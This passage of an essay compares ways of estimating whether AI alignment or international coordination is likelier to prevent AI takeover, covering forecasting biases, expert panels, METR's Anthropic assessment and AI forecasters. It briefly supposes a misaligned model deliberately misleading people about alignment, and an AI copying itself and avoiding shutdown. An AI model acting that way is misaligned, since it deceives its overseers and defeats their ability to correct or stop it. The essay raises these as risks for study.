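The last column comes from the judgments of people who saw the full diagram, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the groups' judgments were inconsistent but not which group was more accurate. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students 16% or 28%, although only 29 mechanics took part.

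In a second study, people who saw a shorter diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The original paper, *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (reprinted in 2012), also reports that people judged a branch more important when the diagram split it in two.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general explanation, which is that people's probability judgments depend on how an event is described as well as on the event itself. People usually judge an event more likely once someone "unpacks" it by naming what it includes. In one experiment, one group put the probability that an American's death is due to natural causes at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Unpacking the alternative makes the original event seem less likely.

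Doctors also give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. In another test, four groups of physicians each estimated the probability of a different outcome for the same heart patient. Only one of the outcomes could happen, but the four averages added up to 164%.

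A survey that lists five ways a treaty could collapse but asks for a single figure for "alignment fails" would probably make treaties look worse by comparison. This is hard to correct for afterwards. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that even when there are just two possibilities, people's estimates sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less.

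Avoiding detail altogether would also be unwise, because a longer list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities that are similarly specific. The same advice applies to estimates for alignment and coordination.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, and thought he had at most a 50% chance at each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate the common mistake of listing stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying until the answer is misleadingly small.

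By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%. According to the LessWrong entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's original 2% forecast might have been reasonable. The more likely error was to think that a candidate who had already passed four stages would have only a 50% chance of passing each remaining one.

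An estimate of a treaty's chances could contain the same error. Suppose there is a 40% chance that governments are serious about the danger from AI (all these figures are invented). If they are serious, each of six steps has a 95% chance of success, and if they aren't, each has a 30% chance. Each step on its own then has a 56% chance, and multiplying the six chances gives 3%. But the treaty's real chance is 29%, because serious governments complete all six steps about 74% of the time. Once five steps have succeeded, the governments are almost certainly serious, so the sixth has a chance of about 95%. The steps in alignment can be linked in the same way if alignment is easy or hard in general.

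People also mistake optional steps for required ones. For example, a US president can make some international agreements without the Senate's consent, so Senate ratification doesn't belong in every list of steps.

Jeff Kaufman defended breaking estimates into steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had also criticised his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability would be high enough for him to sign up. He argued that there are few other ways to estimate something large and uncertain, and that going through the steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do.

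Kaufman's defence and Yudkowsky's warning are compatible. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Even when the total is too low, the steps show where people disagree. Two forecasters who both give a treaty a 10% chance may find that one doubts states will sign it and the other doubts inspectors can find hidden chips, so they would want different research.

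Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can distort an estimate in both directions. A forecaster who never gives a required step more than 95% can't get above 36% for a route with twenty steps. One who never gives an alternative way to succeed less than 5% can't get below 64% for a route with twenty independent alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns about this inflation. An advocate of either route could exploit both effects by listing many ways for the favoured route to succeed and many required steps for its rival.

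### Counting conditions

If the probabilities are so easy to distort, it is tempting to count conditions instead. Michael Dickens does this in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, using Google's safety plan of April 2025, which Dickens considers the best from a leading AI company. Dickens lists eight conditions that the plan needs:

- AI improves fairly predictably, without large jumps.
- There is time to find protective measures once stronger abilities appear.
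- Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests can reveal dangerous abilities.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
- Google gives enough computing power to alignment research.
- An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat.
- An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

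Dickens prefers plans with fewer conditions and plans with several independent chances to succeed. Suppose a plan has three actions, each depending on a different condition with an independent 50% chance of holding. The plan has a 12.5% chance of working if all three conditions must hold, but an 87.5% chance if any one is enough. The fifth condition on the list has some of this advantage because there are three ways to meet it.

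Dickens judges that, of Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's four strategies, an off switch followed by a halt depends on the fewest conditions. Dickens concedes in a footnote that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to what matters, their joint probability. Eight independent conditions at 95% each have a 66% chance of all being met, which is higher than the 25% chance for two at 50% each. The count also depends on the wording. "States monitor and restrict AI worldwide" is one condition, but it would become a dozen if someone wrote it out in as much detail as Dickens gives to Google's plan. Several of the eight conditions would probably also apply again when the halt ended.

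Counting conditions gives a reliable answer in one case. If one plan needs everything another needs and something more, it can't be more likely to succeed. Alignment and coordination don't fit that pattern, since each needs things the other doesn't. Listing their conditions is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for ranking the two.

### The spread behind a best guess

Even when the steps are well chosen, people are unsure what probability to give each one. In 2022, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the charitable foundation Future Fund, argued that multiplying best guesses hides this uncertainty. It used a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Forty-two people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each, assuming that human-level AI is invented, and the product of their average answers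 was 18.7%.

The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every question and multiplied the six answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. One very low answer was enough to make the whole product small, and no high answer could make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The author's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results. (For *n* results, that is the *n*th root of their product.)

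To see what happened in a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. Each step has either a 10% or a 90% chance, and we can't tell which.

| | Second step 10% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First step 10% | 1% | 9% |
| First step 90% | 9% | 81% |

The best guess for each step is 50%, which gives 25% for both. Three of the four cells are below 10%, and the geometric mean of all four is 9%. But the ordinary average is still 25%, which is the figure to use for a bet on whether the catastrophe will happen. So the survey's 18.7% wasn't wrong as an overall chance, if the answers were any good. The simulations added a description of the possible worlds behind that figure, many of them fairly safe and a few extremely dangerous. The author similarly argued that "means are misleading" and wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in.

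The ordinary average stays at 25% only because the chances of the two steps vary independently. If both steps always had the same chance, the average would be 41%. Picking each answer from a random respondent also makes the answers independent, even though someone who expects alignment to be hard may give high answers to several questions.

The author acknowledged that the results depend on every step being necessary. A comparison of routes also depends on what the steps lead to. Carlsmith's steps lead to a catastrophe, whereas people usually list the steps to a successful treaty. If each list has six steps at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe is 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of avoiding it, but the chance of a successful treaty is only 26%. Alignment then looks almost three times as promising as coordination, even though the probabilities of the steps are the same.

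Sensitivity tests, which change one input at a time, can show which steps deserve more study. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts had a combined estimate of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. The two groups differed most on whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the full group at 57%. The essay attributes almost all of the gap to this question. But putting the experts' answer into the full group's calculation raises the total to about 25%, so the question seems to account for only a little over half of the gap.

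Estimating each step as a range shows how uncertain the overall estimate is. If a route needs four steps and each has a 70% to 90% chance of success, the route's chance lies between 24% and 66%. When the ranges for both routes are that wide and overlap almost completely, a difference of a few percentage points between the best guesses shouldn't determine which route is judged more likely to succeed.

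### Belief and plausibility

Asking forecasters for a range still assumes that a probability is the right thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) recommends asking for more than a probability. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance, and thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance.

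He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three sides are unknown. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6 in rolling a star, rather than the 1/3 someone might infer from the visible sides alone. Up to four sides could have a star, so the "Plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, without which both would equal the probability.

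An expert can express this as three numbers that add up to 100%: the strength of the evidence for an outcome, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. The first number is called belief, and belief plus ignorance is called plausibility. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing belief by the total evidence for and against. The table applies this method to the chance that each route prevents takeover, using invented figures.

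| Route | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10% | 15% | 75% | 85% | 40% |
| Coordination | 32% | 48% | 20% | 52% | 40% |

This forecaster gives both routes a 40% chance but knows much less about alignment, so new evidence would change the alignment estimate more. If a study moved five points from ignorance to evidence for success, alignment's probability would rise to 50% and coordination's only to about 44%. Someone who knew more about machine learning than diplomacy might swap the two rows.

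The same method can show that people are mistaken about what they disagree on. Lohn considers a worried group that puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group that puts it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. He adds that the reasons the groups gave suggest otherwise.

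Combining experts' estimates is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If each instead counts the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, their estimates partly conflict. Yager's rule for combining them treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives about 4% for both. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for researchers who have read the same papers.

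Lohn admits that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and that estimates of Belief may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice making them. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

That seems right, because a funder who had only Belief and Plausibility would often be unable to choose. In the table, alignment's chance could be anywhere from 10% to 85% and coordination's from 32% to 52%, so the funder couldn't tell which to support, or whether another $100 million would do more for one than for the other. Having no numbers at all would be worse. Two people can agree that a treaty is "plausible" while one means 5% and the other 60%, and nobody could later check which of them had forecast better.

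### Rules for an even breakdown

The table divides both routes into four required steps, with two ways of completing each.

| Required step | Alignment | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Find something that could work | Human researchers find a method, or trusted AIs do | Negotiators find terms they can verify by tracking chips, or by inspecting data centres |
| Get everyone who matters to accept it | Developers adopt the method by choice, or because the law requires it | States join because they fear AI, or because others offer them something in return |
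| Make it hold under pressure | The method works on systems beyond those tested, or developers notice in time that it doesn't | Inspectors find secret projects, or secret projects stay too small to matter |
| Keep it working until the end of 2050 | Later systems built by AIs stay aligned, or people stop building them | The limits stay in force, or they end once AI is safe |

An even comparison would also follow these rules:

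- Both lists give the steps to avoiding takeover, not the steps to takeover on one side and to success on the other.
- Both have the same number of levels, required steps and alternative ways, and each includes an entry for ways that nobody has named.
- Each route's advocates write its list, since they are less likely to forget ways it could succeed. Supporters of the other route can point out a missing requirement, and the advocates then have to fit it in.
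- Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and takes into account what their success would reveal about the world.
- Forecasters also estimate each route's total chance directly, before they see the product of the steps. In the 2022 survey the direct answers averaged 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% from multiplying.

Both routes can be given the same number of steps even if one has more requirements, because a step that combines several difficult requirements should get a lower probability. For example, if getting every state to join is harder than getting every developer to adopt a method, it can be given a lower probability without being split into three steps.

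Two lists with the same number of steps can still differ in detail, because the steps in one may be larger. To check whether the division into steps affects the ranking, estimators can ask a separate group to work from lists with two steps per route. If alignment is ahead with four steps per route and coordination is ahead with two, the ranking depends on how people wrote the lists, and neither result is a good reason to prefer a route.

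## Who could make a credible estimate?

Rules for breaking down the two routes don't help much unless suitable people supply the numbers. We can judge any candidate by five tests:

- Knowledge: the estimators understand both machine learning and international politics.
- Record: they have made many forecasts that other people have scored.
- Access: they can see evidence that companies and governments don't publish.
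- No stake: they have nothing to gain from either answer.
- Published reasoning: outsiders can read the evidence and arguments and find mistakes in them.

Hardly anyone knows enough to make a credible estimate alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports that few experts understand both AI development and the fields in which AI might do harm. Comparing alignment with international coordination also requires knowledge of how states negotiate and cheat. A panel can have all this knowledge between its members.

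Some of the tests also conflict. The people with the most access work for AI companies and often own shares in them, while outsiders usually get access by agreeing to keep secret some of what they see. The ratings below are rough.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Scored record | Access | No stake | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | AI | Little | Best, for their own systems | No | Partly |
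| Advocacy groups | Often both | Little | Little | No | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Mostly AI | Some | Little | No, it recommends a deal | Yes |
| Independent evaluators | AI | Little | Good, with permission | Mostly | Partly |
| Academic risk analysts | Methods | Little | Little | Mostly | Yes |
| Forecasting groups | Broad | Best | Little | Mostly | Yes |
| Governments | Politics | Unknown | Could be the best | No | Rarely |
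| International scientific panels | Broad | None | Little | Partly | Yes |

### Where each candidate falls short

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave similar numbers but was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning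 threshold.

Advocacy groups have a different kind of stake. MIRI's governance researchers know a good deal about both AI and treaties, and they publish their arguments in detail. But they have publicly committed themselves to supporting a halt, so if they gave it a high chance, they would persuade few people who didn't already agree.

The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts that outsiders can score, and revises them when the evidence goes against them. But it also recommends a deal that comes out best in its own estimates. Its views are not independent of METR's, so treating the two organisations as separate sources would count some of the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November mainly in response to METR's work, and METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, among its technical staff.

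Academic risk analysts have useful tools. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Delphi panels, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's anonymous answers. It also covers copulas, which are formulas for how uncertain quantities vary together. Copulas could represent the tendency of alignment and coordination to fail in the same circumstances, but someone still has to supply the numbers.

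Governments could get more evidence than anyone else. They have intelligence about rival states, and legislatures can demand documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. However, a government would be a party to any deal, and it would weaken its negotiating position if it honestly published the chance that it would sign or how long it expected to comply.

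The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UN's forty-member scientific panel on AI would be better placed to commission an estimate than to make one. They have more standing with governments than a private group could have, but both mainly summarise existing research and avoid recommending policies. Members from many countries also have to agree on a text, which tends to hide the disagreements that a forecast should show.

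### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to combine access with published reasoning. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

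Most of the evidence that outsiders can check comes from an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably believe progress had barely accelerated.

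METR's staff had seen more, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A forecaster comparing the routes would particularly want that analysis, because bottlenecks affect how long both researchers and diplomats have.

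Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult questions rather than trust the evaluators' judgment. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its report on the attack on Hugging Face, but the November assessment could not, because readers can't examine the evidence that mattered most.

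In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic reasonably defends withholding safety information from the public when it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Publishing methods that speed up AI research could also make the race worse. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

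Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its data still depends on that company. And this access produced an estimate of how fast one company is improving its models, which is only one of the many things a comparison of the routes needs.

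### Experts against superforecasters

Forecasting groups have little access, but they have done the most to find out whose judgment deserves trust. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, with proven records on short-term questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

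The experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives their estimates as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, an eightfold difference. The superforecasters could argue that people who study a danger may have chosen to do so because it already worried them. The experts could point out that superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a year or two.

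FRI later scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. But both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table, with figures from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks.

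| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave the actual results 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Faster progress than expected would raise all three scores, so the results amount to little more than one surprise. The evidence therefore favours the experts by probably nearer 3 to 1 than the 17 or so to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent. The results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the risk. FRI's scoring did not settle whether people who forecast well over a few years are also better judges of danger over a century.

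The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration of 2023 was meant to explain such disagreements, but its worried and sceptical groups still disagreed widely at the end. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. So even good forecasters would need answers from somebody with access to the AI systems.

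### What the expert panel has and hasn't asked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

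These estimates are conditional, so an advocate of coordination can't infer from them that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 8 percentage points. In many of the futures with slow progress, AI is slow because the technology proved difficult, and difficult technology may also be less dangerous in 2050. An agreement that held back technology that was ready to advance could reduce the risk by less, or by more if researchers used the time well.

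FRI's summary of the wave includes no question on a treaty or an agreed pause. The closest question is when the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. One government restricting its own companies is also very different from rival states agreeing on a limit.

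In a survey described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents thought that a binding international treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035. They were judging what a treaty would do if it existed, so we can't infer from their answers how likely they thought one was.

A mistake by FRI also shows why published reasoning matters. FRI asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. It then described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. Readers were able to point out the error only because FRI had published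 the exact question. FRI then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Weighting experts by their record

The tournament compared groups, but members of the same group can differ greatly in skill. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to account for these differences in structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments. Experts answer both the questions of interest and test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The better an expert does on the test questions, the more weight their other answers get.

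For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, and thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below them. These figures divide the possible values into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% in the highest. If *p*ᵢ is the expected share for a range, *s*ᵢ the actual share and *N* the number of test questions, the mismatch is

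D = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Suppose two experts have each answered ten test questions.

| True values in each range | Lowest | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest | D | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
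| Careful expert | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by another that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the overconfident expert scores three times as high for narrowness, the careful expert gets about 99% of the weight. Organisers can also give no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is too low.

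The method has often been useful in practice. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reviews 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 and finds that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate on questions from their own field. In their *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighting by performance beat equal weighting in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. Performance weighting loses some of its advantage when some of the test questions are used to set the weights and the rest to judge them. Researchers can rarely check the forecasts that matter, because the true answers usually aren't available.

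Applying the method here would require test questions about both AI and politics. For AI, experts could estimate the best score on a named benchmark six months from now, or how much a safety method reduces misbehaviour in an experiment that is finished but not yet published. For politics, they could estimate how many states will ratify a new agreement within a year, or how many of a treaty's planned inspections will take place. Some questions should connect the two subjects, such as how many governments will change their rules within six months of the next major AI incident.

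Yes-or-no questions need a different score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Questions about the past are less useful, because a historian may remember the answer and an AI system may have seen it in training.

The set should also include questions on which AI progress could disappoint. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, but the best score was close to 80%. If every test question were about whether AI would beat expectations, the method might give the most weight to people who always predict fast progress.

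### Could AI systems do it?

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores whether language models could stand in for expert panels, which would make it cheap to ask thousands of questions. On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's latest comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) calls statistically insignificant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that FRI's benchmark gave a similar result in July.

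Some earlier claims that AI had caught up were weaker. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions the reliability of tests that use past events, because information about the answers can leak into the system. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term and had plenty of data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake too, but its objection matters here because comparing the routes requires forecasts decades ahead.

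The systems are also least proven on the kinds of question that this comparison needs most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses three of them:

- Conditional questions, such as how likely takeover is if states sign a treaty. FRI found about a year ago that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.
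- Causal questions, such as how much the treaty itself would help. No study has measured how well AI systems answer them. FRI is testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.
- Questions about AI progress. In summer 2026 the best forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Alexander gives this as an example of how they keep underestimating AI.

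The makers of AI forecasters have an interest in their systems appearing accurate. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Public tournaments can check claims like this.

The underlying models create a more serious conflict of interest. Alexander explains that an AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software that guides its research. The companies that train these models would gain if people believed that alignment was going well or that a treaty was hopeless. Training could unintentionally bias a model's answers on those subjects, and a misaligned model might give misleading answers about alignment on purpose. A good record on elections and inflation wouldn't rule out either problem.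 A panel could put the same questions to models from competing developers and investigate any large differences, but all the models might share a bias. It would be safer to use AI systems for short-term questions and for finding inconsistencies, and to leave the final estimates to people.

### A workable panel

No candidate passes all five tests, so a credible estimate would have to come from several of them working together. For example, a panel could have 24 members: eight who study AI, eight who know international politics, including former arms inspectors and negotiators, and eight with excellent forecasting records. None would own shares in AI companies or work for a group that campaigns for either route.

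Advocates of each route would write the case for it, list its steps under the rules for an even breakdown, and answer the panel's questions, but they would not vote. For example, MIRI's governance researchers could present the case for a halt, and alignment researchers from AI companies could explain why they expect their methods to work.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that the panel could adapt. It uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Members research a question and make a private estimate, discuss their reasons as a group, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates. Experts do simple calibration exercises beforehand, and superforecasters question their reasons during the discussion.

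Each member should give probabilities for four cases: only alignment would be enough to prevent takeover, only coordination would, either would, or neither would. The organisers should then average each case across the members. Suppose an optimist gives each route an 80% chance, a pessimist gives each a 20% chance, and both treat the routes as independent. The chance that at least one route would work is then 96% for the optimist and 36% for the pessimist, and the average is 66%. If the organisers averaged the estimates for each route first, they would get 50% for each and then a 75% chance that at least one works. That is nine points too high, because averaging first leaves out the possibility that the pessimist is right about both routes.

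The panel would also need confidential evidence. Three or four members could sign agreements with AI companies, and perhaps with governments, to read material that the others couldn't see. They would publish their estimates from before and after reading it. If their average estimate of the chance of successful alignment fell from 40% to 25%, readers would learn how much the hidden evidence had changed the members' views, though not why. Companies might refuse, but Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions.

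Short-term indicator questions would make the panel's reasoning easier to test. One might be whether the United States and China will let each other's inspectors into an AI data centre before the end of 2028. Suppose a member puts the chance of avoiding takeover by 2050 at 60% and the chance of inspections at 10%. If inspections would raise the 60% to 78%, their absence should lower it to 58%, because 10% × 78% + 90% × 58% = 60%. At the end of 2028, other people could score the 10% forecast and check whether the member had changed the main estimate as promised.

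The panel should update its estimates at least twice a year, and again after any major incident or agreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute did not repeat a question to its expert panel until spring 2026, nearly a year after first asking it. That is too slow when one well-known group of forecasters can change its mind drastically in three months. The questions' wording and most of the members should stay the same, so that a change in the estimate reflects a change in people's views.

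Finally, the panel should publish every member's estimates and reasons without names. It should report the combined results twice, once with members weighted equally and once with them weighted by their performance on the test questions. If alignment is ahead under one weighting and coordination under the other, the panel hasn't found a reliable ranking.

### Does skill on small questions carry over?

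A sceptic could accept this design and still argue that nobody's record on small questions is evidence of how well they would forecast an unprecedented one. Someone who is good at forecasting ratifications and benchmark scores has never had to forecast how a superintelligence would behave. The tournament supports this argument, since experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that resolved, but their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. Some evidence also suggests that forecasts are worse where more is at stake. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts, in which forecasts mostly matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

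We also can't wait for better data, because humanity will develop superintelligence for the first time only once. Facing 100 independent dangers would give us fairly good evidence about which of the tournament's groups was right. If each had a 3% chance, humanity would have only a 5% chance of escaping all of them, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance.

The best reply is that test questions can show whom not to trust, even if they can't show who is right. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time on familiar questions has given us no reason to believe a narrow range on a harder one. People also have to decide what to fund and which laws to pass. If they ignore forecasting records, they will probably listen to executives and campaigners, whose judgment about alignment and coordination is just as untested.

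Much of the comparison has precedents. States have signed treaties, cheated on them and caught one another cheating, and researchers can test whether a safety method still works on the next generation of models. Forecasting records on such questions are relevant to most steps in each route, but they are far less informative about whether a method that works on today's systems would work on a superintelligence. For that step, the panel should give its members equal weight and publish the full spread of their answers, even if it runs from 5% to 90%.
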